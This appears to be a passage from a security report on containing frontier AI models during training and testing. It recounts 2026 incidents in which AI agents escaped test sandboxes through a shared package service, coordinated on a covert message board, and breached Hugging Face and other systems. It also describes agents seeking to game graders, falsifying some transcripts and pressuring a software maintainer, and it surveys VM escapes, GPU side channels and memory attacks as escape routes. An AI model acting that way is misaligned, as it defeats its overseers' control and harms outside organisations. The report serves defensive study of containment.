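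A cap also restricts the experiment. If a model writes 100 tokens per second, or roughly 400 characters, one megabit per second is enough for about 300 copies running at once. A training run with thousands of simultaneous attempts would have to wait for the connection. Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing the model's written reasoning before its answers leave the enclave, or having it send only a plan for weaker models to carry out. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* describes a similar arrangement, in which the strongest model gives very short answers to a weaker one, which writes the full text for the user.

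However, a rate limit does little to stop short messages. At one megabit per second, a 16-character password takes about 0.13 milliseconds to send, a 300-character command about 2.4 milliseconds, and a 5,000-character harmful recipe 40 milliseconds. A limit a thousand times lower would stretch the theft of the terabyte to about 250 years, but the command would still get out in 2.4 seconds, and researchers would have to share a connection that carries only 125 characters per second.

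Controlling where messages can go is more useful against a harmful command than limiting the connection's speed, because a command cannot damage a server it has no route to, however fast the connection is. A harmful recipe is harder to stop, because it can do harm once anyone outside has read it, and the results must eventually go to people.

### Training across several sites

Outbound limits are a particular problem for laboratories that spread a training run over several data centres. Guo and Tomlinson explain that laboratories may do this because one site does not have enough power or cooling. The sites then have to exchange large updates. In a method called DiLoCo, each site trains its own copy of the model for a while and then sends the change in its weights since the last exchange. *A Link Budget for Learning* (Reddy, 2026), which simulated such connections, describes each update as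 the size of the model itself. At one megabit per second, a single update to a one-terabyte model could take about three months to send.

*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), by Google DeepMind's Decoupled DiLoCo Team, reports simulations of training a much smaller model, with five billion parameters, at eight sites. Each training step took one second of computing. To keep the accelerators computing 95 per cent of the time, ordinary training needed 198 gigabits per second. The team's method needed 3.3, or 0.84 in the version that used the least bandwidth. Even the least demanding simulation, with two sites and accelerators that computed only half the time, needed 30 megabits per second, which is 30 times the lowest limit in the table.

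The method also works outside simulations. The team used it to train a 12-billion-parameter model on eight groups of machines across the United States, at about the same speed as in a single data centre. But the method's central synchroniser sends updated pieces of the model's weights to the sites, so a connection fast enough for this kind of training is also fast enough for someone to steal the model over it.

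Under the SL5 rules, transfers above the limit must go on encrypted physical media. A courier who delivers one terabyte a day moves data at an average of 93 megabits per second. The security of these transfers depends on the people who handle them, and the two-person rule also covers operations on protected weights.

The long gap between deliveries is a bigger obstacle. In one of the Google DeepMind team's examples, each part of the model was synchronised every 24 steps, or every two minutes at five seconds per step. At that speed, with daily deliveries, each site would take more than 17,000 steps between exchanges. Thiergart and colleagues mention daily exchanges as a speculative option for reinforcement learning. They acknowledge that training over several sites may be infeasible under their rules, and they have asked for other ideas and for evidence on whether network connections could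 be made safe enough.

### Why research insights are harder to confine

RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (July 2026) covers the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better or cheaper. Unlike model weights, these insights are not large files stored in known places. They are valuable because they can improve many future models, whereas stolen weights provide only one. RAND cites an estimate that better algorithms halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A thief can run stolen weights immediately, but needs computers and skilled engineers to use an insight.

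Insights are often too small to have what RAND calls a "size defense", and the most valuable ones are not necessarily the hardest to steal. RAND's example is the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind today's large language models. Someone could have leaked that idea by being overheard on the phone. A cap on outbound data is almost useless against such leaks.

A laboratory can keep weights on its servers and off employees' laptops, but insights are spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories. RAND considers it extremely difficult, and perhaps impossible, to isolate them completely. A researcher who studies results on an air-gapped network still remembers them at home. RAND lists 44 ways insights can leak. The experts it consulted rated those that work through people, including careless conversation, as highly feasible for every class of attacker.

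RAND's main remedy is compartmentalisation, which means dividing knowledge so that few people or machines hold all of it. Its five security levels for insights apply this more and more strictly:

- At level 2, teams share sensitive research only with colleagues who need it.
- Level 3 adds formal compartments with lists of authorised people.
- Level 4 uses encryption to separate the compartments and puts systems that work with insights on air-gapped networks.
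- At level 5, nobody may belong to more than one of the most sensitive compartments, and remote work on insights is forbidden. Staff face travel restrictions and might even live on site.

These levels are based on the judgement of 20 experts and a review of the literature, not on laboratory trials. Some of the experts with a background in ordinary cybersecurity doubted that the most advanced physical measures were necessary or worth their cost. Strict compartments would also interfere with research, because AI researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas. RAND expects that, at the highest levels, security will conflict with productivity more for insights than for weights.

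## How models left isolated test environments in 2026

In several tests during 2026, AI models reached computers that their testers had not meant them to access. The best documented case is OpenAI's, which ended in an attack on Hugging Face. The models in that case had to break through barriers to get out, while in most of the other cases an internet connection was already open, by mistake or by design.

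### The shared package service

OpenAI ran the hacking test ExploitGym in containers that had no direct internet connection. When the agents (models that carry out a task by issuing commands) needed extra software, they could request it from an internal package service. This service, OpenAI's own installation of JFrog's Artifactory, fetched packages from the internet for the containers. Some other workloads could read web pages through a second intermediary, WebCache, which applied central rules about what they could reach.

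The package service was connected to the internet, so an agent that could control the service's requests could get online too. Many workloads also used the service at the same time, with the same login. OpenAI wanted most agents to work alone, but they could leave files on the service for others to find, which made it what Lampson called a storage channel between the runs.

### Signs in May and June

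According to OpenAI, an agent first left a file on the package service on 20 April. On 8 May, during a training run, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet from linked documents that it could not open without the internet. OpenAI had not meant the task to be impossible. The agent tried and failed to reach the documents through the package service, but it left a file there. On 12 May, an agent working on another task left a note asking other agents to upload a file it lacked. Other agents began finding such notes on 13 May and adding their own, using the service as an improvised message board.

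On 26 May, agents got onto the internet through the package service for the first time. Less than two hours later, agents in an unrelated workload misused WebCache, the other intermediary. They had permission to use the web through it, but they also used login tokens that Hugging Face users had exposed online. They used the tokens to create a repository on Hugging Face's site and set up a small program there to relay their web requests. OpenAI has found no evidence that this contributed to the July attack.

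Around the same time, an OpenAI team noticed an agent using the message board and some forbidden internet access. The leaders who later handled the security response did not yet understand how significant the board was.

On 26 June, agents doing ExploitGym tasks gained administrator rights over the package service. An alert the next day led responders to the test, but on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop. Heavy traffic from the agents brought the service down late on 4 July. Investigators then discovered the takeover, and OpenAI took the service offline on 5 July.

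Staff removed the shared login from new workloads, blocked the flaws they had found and brought a rebuilt service online early on 6 July. The rebuild also erased the message board. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July.

These repairs dealt with the known flaws but kept the basic design, in which the models under test could reach a shared service with an internet connection. Rebuilding also could not undo what a model had learned. During the weeks when the message board and the route to the internet were available, OpenAI had trained the internal research model that would lead the July attack. OpenAI later found that agents in one of the training runs that contributed to this model had probed their surroundings increasingly often. Some had earned high scores by doing so, and the training would have reinforced the habit.

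### From the sandbox to Hugging Face

Three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service failed on 6 July. Another attempt succeeded just after midnight (UTC) on 8 July, less than two days after the service came back. Later that day, agents found a new way to leave messages on the service.

On 9 July, two agents separately took control of the virtual machine that contained their sandbox. One of them then tried to connect directly to the internet. OpenAI's network controls blocked the attempt, but this made little difference because the agent got out through the package service instead.

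The agents expected Hugging Face to hold material about their test. On 10 July one of them found 14 working user logins in a public dataset and shared them on the message board. Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran commands on 41 of the company's production workers, which process users' datasets. They took full control of at least one machine, gained administrator-level access to a cluster, and downloaded four private code repositories and a limited amount of internal data. They went from access to a single worker to high-level access across several clusters in less than 13 hours.

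One agent broke into an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud company, and the agents used it as a relay. The break-in did not affect Modal's own platform. The agents also stored files in somebody else's account on another company's storage service, which OpenAI does not name.

On 16 July, Hugging Face announced an intrusion. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On 19 July, a monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged unusual activity connected with the package service. By then, agents had been able to reach the internet for eleven and a half days.

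The attack on OpenAI's own systems worsened in the hours after the alert, as agents read 956 stored secrets, such as keys to other systems, and became administrators of an internal cluster. Staff began stopping the test runs about five and a half hours after the alert. On 20 July they connected the activity with the intrusion at Hugging Face and told Hugging Face. OpenAI disclosed its role publicly on 21 July. It reported no effect on its customers' data or on its products.

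OpenAI blocked ExploitGym completely and removed the package service from the research environment. At first it also denied research workloads all outgoing network access and required each to run in a small virtual machine. By 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the research model, and it moved the weights to restricted storage.

In the longer term, OpenAI plans two separate layers of network control, one at the sandbox and one at the cluster, which a compromised workload cannot change. High-risk workloads may have no internet access, either directly or through another service. OpenAI also wants to be able to halt a whole category of tests at once.

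### The assessment by METR and Redwood Research

Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) concentrates on 7 to 13 July. The investigators took no payment, but OpenAI could remove non-public information from their account. Fortune (2026) notes that OpenAI set the dates. The agreed scope also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and planned repairs. The assessment is therefore good evidence of what the agents did once the barriers failed, but it cannot confirm that the new barriers work.

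OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, which it meant to isolate from one another. About 1,200 of them used the message board between 8 and 13 July and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. Within three hours of the first message on the main board, 53 agents had posted there. About 700 agents later took part in the attack. Once it was under way, more than 90 per cent of those active on the board joined in.

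The agents divided up the work and shared what they found. Some risked failing their own task to run an experiment for the others. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the group did things that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have done, even given a very long time. A laboratory that tests its sandbox against one agent at a time could therefore overestimate how well it will contain thousands of agents that share a service behind it.

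The attack also seems to have slowed partly by accident. Early on 12 July, many of the agents, including the most important coordinators, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think an unexpected outside process probably ended them. OpenAI had not yet noticed the attack, so this was presumably not a response to it. Hugging Face locked the remaining agents out on 13 July.

The two accounts differ about why the agents attacked. OpenAI's technical report emphasises that they were looking for solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had worked out within hours how to produce the correct answer to any task without solving it. But the agents expected the scoring program to check how they had obtained the answer, and they seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about that program. OpenAI's version of the program made no such check. OpenAI's *The Hugging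 Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) also describes this mistaken expectation, so the accounts differ mostly in emphasis. The difference still matters for containment because hiding the answers more carefully would not have removed the agents' main reason to leave.

The two accounts differ more sharply over the agents' records. OpenAI observed attempts to falsify them but reports that none affected the logs its graders and monitors used. Wijk and colleagues found altered results in about 7 per cent of the transcripts they received. All were small, obvious trials of the technique, but the reviewers could not rule out having missed subtler changes. They also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack, to read the transcripts.

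According to both accounts, impossible tasks were a major cause of the escapes. Agents that could not solve a task in the intended way kept looking for another way. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

### Tests that were meant to be offline

Irregular, a security company that tests models for several laboratories, gave OpenAI's models a contest in which they had to find hidden information by attacking a simulated network. According to OpenAI (2026), Irregular told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the environment connected.

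In one test, the fictional target happened to have the same name as a real website. The model attacked the real site, apparently treating it as part of the simulation, and then used login details it found there. It exploited a basic flaw and did not have to break out of any containment. Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July and paused the tests. It has found no effect beyond the site's own data.

Other laboratories' models had similar incidents in the same environment. When laboratories share an outside evaluator, one wrong setting can expose the public to several laboratories' models at once.

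Anthropic announced three cases of its own on 30 July, after searching about 141,000 test transcripts. The tests ran with the usual hacking safeguards off. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), one model ended its attack when it realised that it had already entered a cloud account unconnected with the contest.

The search had missed a batch of transcripts, which Anthropic found in August while gathering material for METR. The batch contained a fourth case, which had gone unnoticed for about seven months. SecurityWeek reports that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into another organisation's system in January 2026, also during a hacking test. Further analysis found no other cases of comparable severity.

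OpenAI had another lapse on 20 September, when a faulty name-lookup server allowed limited internet access. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) had reported in August that every major AI laboratory had disclosed recent cyber incidents. That would include Meta.

### Tests with the internet on by design

AISI, by contrast, had connected its agents to the internet on purpose. In a test that began on 25 July, it told them to break into three linked simulated networks. The instructions listed the networks the agents could attack and several systems they could not, but did not explain how the agents could use the open internet. AISI considers this omission a possible cause of what followed.

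AISI counted 19 events in which models went beyond the test. OpenAI describes the two that involved its model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In one, the model used a login token that another laboratory's agent had left publicly accessible, and registered accounts with outside services. In the other, it made a server inside the test reachable from the internet. The server held attack material meant for the simulated network, but the setup did not work, and there is no evidence that any outside system contacted the server.

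The other events involved Anthropic's models. AISI reported that Claude Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI found no resulting harm.

Monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, and AISI contained the activity within about an hour. AISI's written limits had failed, but it noticed the problem much sooner than OpenAI had.

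| Case | Intended limit | What let the models past it | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | No direct internet access | Flaws in a shared package service | Alert on 19 July, 11 days after agents got online |
| OpenAI's models at Irregular | No internet access | Misconfigured environment | Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July |
| Anthropic's first three cases | No internet access | Misconfigured environment | Search of old transcripts, disclosed on 30 July |
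| Anthropic's January case | No internet access | Misconfigured environment | Later search in August, about seven months afterwards |
| AISI's test | Written limits on targets, internet on | Models disregarded or misread the limits | Alert on 28 July, three days after the test began |

A second set of cases at Anthropic also involved access that somebody had allowed. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, lists four kinds of behaviour:

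- running commands on a server by exploiting a basic flaw
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- reaching data that required a token or a fee
- getting round the limits of the tool that fetched web pages

Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic informed the agencies and briefed the White House. It judged the real-world impact minimal and the behaviour much less serious than the earlier break-ins. These cases are still evidence that a restricted browsing tool may not make live access safe, because submitting a web form can have real consequences without any hacking.

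### The pauses and the stored web

Immediately after the July incident, OpenAI stopped its most advanced models from running in research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools that could reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to run code and then reviewed each workload separately.

On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release while it strengthened and tested its research environments. Its largest planned training run was still on hold, and many other workloads had to wait until they met the new security requirements.

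OpenAI acted partly because of the July incident and partly because it had early evidence that Astra, an unreleased model, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its safety policy. According to Fortune (2026), that policy already committed the company to pause at this level, and OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face attack. Fortune also reports that OpenAI had never before paused AI development over safety concerns.

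The changes are slow and require substantial computing. OpenAI estimates that its expanded monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing as the model activity it covers. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that a laboratory should have to document the safety of a frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it.

Anthropic halted hacking tests that could reach the internet while it reviewed its systems. It also paused external tests of unreleased models and, briefly, internal tests. In mid-August it said its safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Two weeks later, Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that Anthropic had also paused some training.

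The tests have since resumed with more controls. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* describes a classifier that checks whether a model is aggressively probing its environment, trying to escape or unexpectedly gaining internet access. If so, the system blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. This might have helped at Irregular, where the models had internet access that no one had planned.

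In October both companies went further and cut live web access for much of their work. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reported that Anthropic ended live web access for internal evaluations when it made its disclosures on 9 October. This rule would not necessarily have prevented Anthropic's first four cases, since a misconfiguration at an outside evaluator can still leave a connection open.

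OpenAI followed on 23 October with a change to training. Its most advanced models now use a stored copy of the web during training, according to Kitson (2026) in *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*. Campbell (2026), in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, linked the decision to the year's incidents. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes the new offline environment and the return to frontier training after a test in which its own models attacked the barriers and found some new ways through.

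An intermediary such as WebCache has to send a request outside to fetch a live page, and a model may be able to put a message in that request or make it do something other than read. If the laboratory stores copies of pages instead, the model's requests go no further than the store. The laboratory still has to bring in new pages, but it can do this separately, without letting the model choose what to contact.

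### Realism or an air gap

Security experts who call for full air gaps can cite the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's agents repeatedly found flaws in the package service, but they could not have used them to reach another company if the service had been offline. An air gap also protects against undiscovered flaws.

The Irregular cases support this view less directly, because the environment was already supposed to be offline but a setting failed. A physical gap is easier to verify than a firewall's configuration, though somebody still has to check that it exists before each test.

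An air gap would have given less protection to OpenAI's own systems, because agents used internal connections to build the message board and take over the package service in June. If the same thing happened behind an air gap, the public would be safer, but the laboratory could still lose control of its research cluster.

Removing internet access can also give a model more reason to try to break out of its test environment. The first attempts in May came from agents whose tasks required files they could not download. OpenAI found that agents were especially likely to probe their environment when they lacked tools or internet access they expected to have. A laboratory that takes a test offline therefore needs to check that every task can be done offline, or give the model an acceptable way to report that a task is impossible. OpenAI is now training its models to stop safely in such cases.

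Evaluators who want live internet access argue that an offline test may underestimate a model. A real attacker can look up a newly published flaw or download a tool during an attack. This concern is reasonable when a test is meant to measure the most a model can do.

The incidents suggest that a test can have much of this realism without a live connection. A laboratory can store tools and web pages in advance. OpenAI reports that its model could have completed the task in AISI's test without its two unsanctioned actions. Live access can also spoil a measurement, because a model that finds an answer online has not shown that it can discover the flaw itself.

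Testing behaviour gives a stronger reason for realism than testing skill does. Anthropic recreated the AISI scenario as a simulation and tested two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. They took harmful actions substantially less often than Mythos 5 had, and only after stating that the environment was simulated. Anthropic is therefore cautious about applying the result to the real world. A model might behave better around real systems, and a fully enclosed test cannot establish whether it would.

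But the model at Irregular attacked a real website, apparently treating it as simulated. Telling a model that it is offline may make it less careful, which is dangerous if it is actually online.

OpenAI's position lies between the two. In its August report, it said that some research needs web pages or software packages from outside. High-risk workloads may use only a cached service, while others may fetch live pages if OpenAI approves each case and applies the same security controls. The events of May and July show the risk of this approach, because agents misused both of the intermediaries that OpenAI had set up to make outside access safe. The stored web is a more cautious version of the same compromise. It gives models the information they need, but researchers can't use it to test how a model would deal with a live service that responds to it.

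Better instructions might reduce the risk with few drawbacks. In a test OpenAI devised after the incident, models could be more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym when they ran with the software and instructions of the ordinary ChatGPT product. A laboratory could probably add some of these instructions without hiding a model's hacking skills. But they would be a poor substitute for a barrier, because even a hundredfold reduction leaves some risk when a test launches tens of thousands of agents, and at OpenAI one agent's discovery soon reached hundreds of others.

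The year's cases suggest that hacking tests with the safeguards off are better run on stored material with no live connection. Live access is easier to justify when evaluators need to study how a real outside service behaves. OpenAI has said it will review how it assesses outside testers' requests for internet access or weaker safeguards, along with their monitoring and rules for stopping a test.

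## Leaks between workloads that share machines

The agents in OpenAI's July incident exchanged messages through a shared package service. Removing such a service closes that path, but two programs on one server can still affect each other through the hardware they share. An air gap doesn't prevent this, because both programs are inside it.

### What two workloads on one server share

A workload is any job a computer runs, such as a tenant's website or a single test of a model. Two workloads on the same server, or host, usually share several parts:

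- *Caches* are small, fast memories that hold copies of recently used data. A workload that fills a cache pushes out its neighbour's data, which the neighbour then takes longer to read.
- *Main memory* holds both workloads' data in neighbouring cells and can serve only so many requests at once.
- *Storage* slows down for everyone when one workload writes heavily.
- *Links* between processors have limited capacity, so one workload's traffic can delay another's.
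- *Scheduling* divides the processor's time, and a program can measure how long it waits for its turn.

Software can stop one workload from opening another's files, but it cannot easily hide the delays that occur when both compete for the same part of a machine. *Dissecting the GPU Load/Store Unit and Exposing Its Security Risks* (2026) notes that covert channels on graphics processors (GPUs) usually depend on this competition, called contention. In a side channel, the delays come from the victim's ordinary work.

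### Finding a neighbour in a public cloud

An attacker in a public cloud first has to get a virtual machine onto the victim's server. In *Hey, You, Get Off of My Cloud*, Ristenpart, Tromer and colleagues (2009) found that renting a few dollars' worth of virtual machines on Amazon's EC2 service gave them a 40 per cent chance of placing one on the same server as a chosen target. Two cooperating virtual machines on the same server could then pass messages through a cache at about 0.2 bits per second. At that rate, sending a 256-bit encryption key would take 21 minutes, and sending a terabyte of model weights would take more than a million years.

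Later channels were much faster. *Hello from the Other Side* (Maurice et al., 2017) reports sending more than 40 kilobytes per second without errors between two EC2 machines, again through a cache. At that rate, the key would take under a millisecond to send and the terabyte about 290 days.

Ristenpart and colleagues considered several technical fixes but preferred the simple option of letting worried customers pay for their own server. Amazon began offering this in 2011. An operator can also reserve part of the cache for each workload. This blocks signals through the reserved parts, but it leaves each workload with a smaller cache and doesn't block signals through memory, storage or links.

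### Leaks in and between AI processors

Servers for AI often contain eight or more GPUs joined by fast links. *Spy in the GPU-box* (Dutta et al., 2023) reports that a program on one GPU in Nvidia's DGX servers could disturb a cache on another GPU over such a link. Two cooperating programs could use this to send data at 3.95 megabytes per second, enough to move a terabyte in about three days. A spying program could also identify the application running on the other GPU. An operator can block this path between tenants by renting each group of linked GPUs to only one tenant at a time.

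However, using separate GPUs without a direct link may not be enough to prevent leaks. *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (2026) describes a timing channel between GPUs that runs through their server's memory system. Two tenants would need separate servers to avoid sharing that system.

Operators can also divide a single chip with Nvidia's Multi-Instance GPU feature, which splits one GPU into as many as seven parts, each with its own share of memory and cache. But *Behind Bars*, presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2026, describes a side-channel attack on these cache partitions. *PAGE404* (2026) reports another way to break the isolation between GPU workloads, through the hardware that moves pages, or blocks of memory. Partitions inside a chip therefore isolate workloads less well than their separate memory might suggest.

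Even a small leak may expose valuable data. According to *Dissecting the GPU Load/Store Unit and Exposing Its Security Risks*, researchers used the timing of memory reads on GPUs to work out keys for AES, a standard encryption method. A newer cache design defeated the original attack, but a later attack, Trident, still recovered the full key. The usual fix is to write encryption software whose running time does not depend on the key.

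*LeftoverLocals* (Sorensen and Khlaaf, 2024) found that some GPUs from AMD, Apple, Qualcomm and Imagination did not clear a small on-chip memory between programs, so one program could read what another had left there without measuring timing. On one AMD card, a spy program could collect about 181 megabytes during a single query to a language model with seven billion parameters, enough to reconstruct the answer. The makers could fix many devices with driver updates that clear the memory between programs.

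Software caches can also leak information. A service that runs a language model often keeps the intermediate results for text it has already processed, so a prompt with the same opening gets a faster reply. *InputSnatch* (2024) describes how one user can use differences in reply time to infer another's input. The operator can give each user a separate cache, but the service then has to process the same text again for each user. This leak matters for high-risk experiments if the model under test and ordinary staff use the same internal service.

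### Memory faults on GPUs

A program may also be able to change data it is not allowed to touch. In a Rowhammer attack, a program reads certain rows of memory so often that it disturbs the electric charge in neighbouring rows and flips some of their bits. Researchers had known of such attacks on ordinary memory for over a decade before *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) demonstrated the first flips in the memory of a separate GPU.

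The researchers produced eight bit flips on Nvidia's A6000, a workstation card that some clouds also offer. In experiments on five image-recognition models, a single flipped bit could cut accuracy by 56 to 80 per cent. They found no flips on an A100, a data-centre GPU with a different kind of memory. They also assumed that the card's error correction was off. Cloud customers can sometimes turn it off to gain speed and memory.

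Nvidia recommended turning on error correction, which stores extra bits with each block of data so that the card can correct one wrong bit and detect two. This was adequate while bit flips were rare. Four attacks published up to early 2026, including GPUHammer, produced 16 to 758 flips per gigabyte on the A6000. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) then produced about 114,000 per gigabyte on the same model, and 72,000 to 377,000 across four models of workstation card.

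With so many flips, several sometimes land in the same block. On an A6000 with error correction on, *GPUThor* caused an average of one uncorrectable error per hour. Each error makes the GPU unusable until someone resets it or restarts the server, which takes up to 20 minutes in a cloud. The researchers also gained administrator control of the computer despite the error correction. They informed Nvidia and the main cloud companies in April 2026, and Nvidia planned a security notice for 25 August.

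All four cards in the later study use GDDR6 memory, while the largest AI accelerators generally use high-bandwidth memory, so these results do not show that the largest accelerators are vulnerable. Lin and colleagues also consider an attack in which an ordinary program tries to take control of a server with only one tenant. A model with direct access to a vulnerable GPU might therefore use the same weakness to leave its sandbox. In a hacking test, a laboratory can often avoid this risk by running the model on separate machines from the sandbox and giving the sandbox no GPU.

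### Software flaws that cross between tenants

A slow channel gives a defender time, but a flaw in the software that separates tenants may let an attacker copy data as fast as the machine allows. Containers are especially exposed because those on one host normally share a kernel, the core of the operating system. Containers that use GPUs also need helper software with extensive rights on the host.

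*NVIDIAScape* (2025) describes a flaw that the security company Wiz found in one such helper, Nvidia's Container Toolkit. A malicious container could use it to take control of the host and then read or change the data and models of every other customer on it. Wiz rated the flaw 9.0 out of 10 for severity and estimated that 37 per cent of cloud environments had vulnerable software. Nvidia fixed it in version 1.17.8 of the toolkit.

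Wiz had also found a flaw at Replicate, a company that runs customers' AI models. Customers shared a server that managed the queue of requests. A malicious model could have reached that server and exposed other customers' prompts and results. Replicate fixed the flaw after Wiz reported it in January 2024.

Virtual machines offer stronger separation because each has its own kernel. But in *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents*, Dinaburg (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT 5.6-Cyber to escape from one on a Linux computer, and it succeeded three times. It first used recently disclosed flaws in the host's kernel. After Dinaburg updated the machine, the model used disclosed flaws that either had fixes that had not yet reached the software packages or had not been classed as security problems. Dinaburg then rebuilt the virtual machine software from the latest source code, and the model found several previously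 unknown flaws.

The model worked for hours with little help, although Dinaburg had to restart the computer by hand when it froze. The test used one computer and one type of virtual machine, so it does not give a general escape rate. But it does show that installing updates promptly is a limited fix, because after each update the model just looked for a different flaw.

### How confidential computing and attestation work

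Confidential computing tries to protect a workload even if somebody else controls the host. Details differ between products, but a typical arrangement with a processor and an AI accelerator works as follows:

1. During manufacture, the maker gives each chip a secret key and issues a certificate for the matching public key.
2. When the machine starts, the chip records a digital fingerprint of the firmware and other software it loads.
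3. The processor creates a protected virtual machine and encrypts its memory with a key that stays inside the processor. The host's own software can see only encrypted data.
4. The accelerator enters a protected mode and sets up an encrypted connection with that virtual machine.
5. The customer sends a random number. The hardware returns a signed report, the attestation, which contains the number and the fingerprints. The number proves that the report is new.
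6. The customer checks the signature against the maker's certificate and the fingerprints against the expected values. If both match, the customer sends the key that decrypts the model weights.

This should greatly reduce the damage from a flaw like the one in Nvidia's toolkit. An attacker who takes over the host can still stop the workload but can't read its memory, because it is encrypted.

Encrypting memory hides its contents but not how long a program takes to use it, so timing leaks can remain. Attestation identifies the software that started, but that software may still have flaws. Neither encryption nor attestation restrains a model inside the protected machine. They can also make the model harder to monitor, because monitoring software on the host can't read the protected memory. The laboratory then has to put a monitor inside the machine, close to the model, or monitor only what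 leaves the machine.

### Physical attacks and the makers' response

In autumn 2025, three groups of academic researchers attacked confidential computing by tampering with the connection between a processor and its memory chips. Their attacks were *Battering RAM* (De Meulemeester and colleagues), *WireTap* (Seto and colleagues) and *TEE.fail* (Chuang and colleagues).

| Attack | Systems affected | Equipment cost | Result |
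|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR4 memory | About $50 | Access to protected memory and false attestation |
| WireTap | Intel SGX, with DDR4 memory | Under $1,000 | Theft of an attestation key |
| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 memory | Under $1,000 | Theft of attestation keys, which also undermined Nvidia's GPU protection |

Intel and AMD replied that physical attacks of this kind lie outside their threat model, the attacks a product should resist. Software updates can't fully fix the problem because it comes from how the processors encrypt memory. In practice, the defence is to prevent attackers from physically reaching the machines.

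That answer is reasonable for a laboratory that guards its own building, but less so for a tenant, who may want confidential computing precisely because the operator's staff can open the server. Anyone with a stolen attestation key can also make another, unprotected computer pass as a protected one until the maker revokes the key.

In their draft SL5 standard, Thiergart and colleagues criticize current accelerators for a related reason. They want an accelerator to block the host's access to its memory by itself, even if an attacker controls the host. In Nvidia's Blackwell generation, memory isolation and code checks still depend on the protected part of the main processor. TEE.fail, an attack on the main processor, illustrates the danger of that dependence because it also undermined trust in the GPU.

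The standard therefore calls for encrypted links between accelerators and for physical protection wherever data must be unencrypted during computation. Thiergart and colleagues see promise in Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design in which the accelerator does not have to trust the main processor. Another option is to run only a few large programs that the laboratory has checked for leaks, both individually and in combination. This would not require the chipmaker's help but would be more complex for the laboratory.

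### OpenAI's test of its own barriers

Confidential computing mainly defends against outsiders and operators. In 2026, OpenAI instead had to separate workloads that were all its own. In the test it reported on 23 October, teams of its strongest models attacked its rebuilt research environment. The attackers included an unreleased model called GPT-6 Astra Cyber, according to *OpenAI cuts live internet from all frontier model training* (Constantin, 2026).

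The agents were assigned these attacks, so the results are weak evidence of how often a model would try such attacks unprompted. The Chinese technology site 虎嗅网 (Huxiu), in *Agent是关不住的* (2026), lists three goals that OpenAI set for the agents: contact an outside server that OpenAI controlled, cross internal boundaries to obtain resources, and exchange information with agents they were supposed to be separated from.

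OpenAI also gave the agents a great deal of help, including source code, configuration details and notes on possible flaws. Some tests assumed that an agent had already escaped its sandbox, evaded the monitors and taken control of the host. In most of the communication tests, the researchers named the kind of channel to examine or supplied a way to encode the messages. *数千亿Token测安全* (凤凰网 [Ifeng], 2026) reports one exception, in which the agents had only a broad list of flaws and devised both the channel and the encoding themselves.

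The experiments took place in copies of the research environment. Cloud providers helped supervise them, and monitors could pause a run that went too far. OpenAI used hundreds of billions of tokens on the exercise. An outside attacker would normally start with less information, though one with stolen documents or an inside source might not.

**Escapes from virtual machines.** OpenAI used microVMs, small virtual machines with few features and so fewer places for flaws. The Stack, a technology news site, reports that an OpenAI engineer had recommended them over containers because they made escape substantially harder, though not impossible. In the October test, some agents combined several flaws to escape a microVM and run code on the host.

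**Limited routes to the internet.** DIGIT's *OpenAI Report Reveals How AI Models Escape Security Controls* (2026) reports that agents found flaws in almost every remaining service that gave the training environment some internet access. They also found weaknesses in login, logging and monitoring services. In one experiment, an agent made a login service fetch an outside address by using a connection that the firewall allowed. Agents that began with control of the host gained limited internet access through internal services.

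This was a hard test of the policy OpenAI announced in August, that compromising one workload or supporting service should not be enough to reach the internet. OpenAI could not remove every connection, because staff needed some of them to run and monitor experiments.

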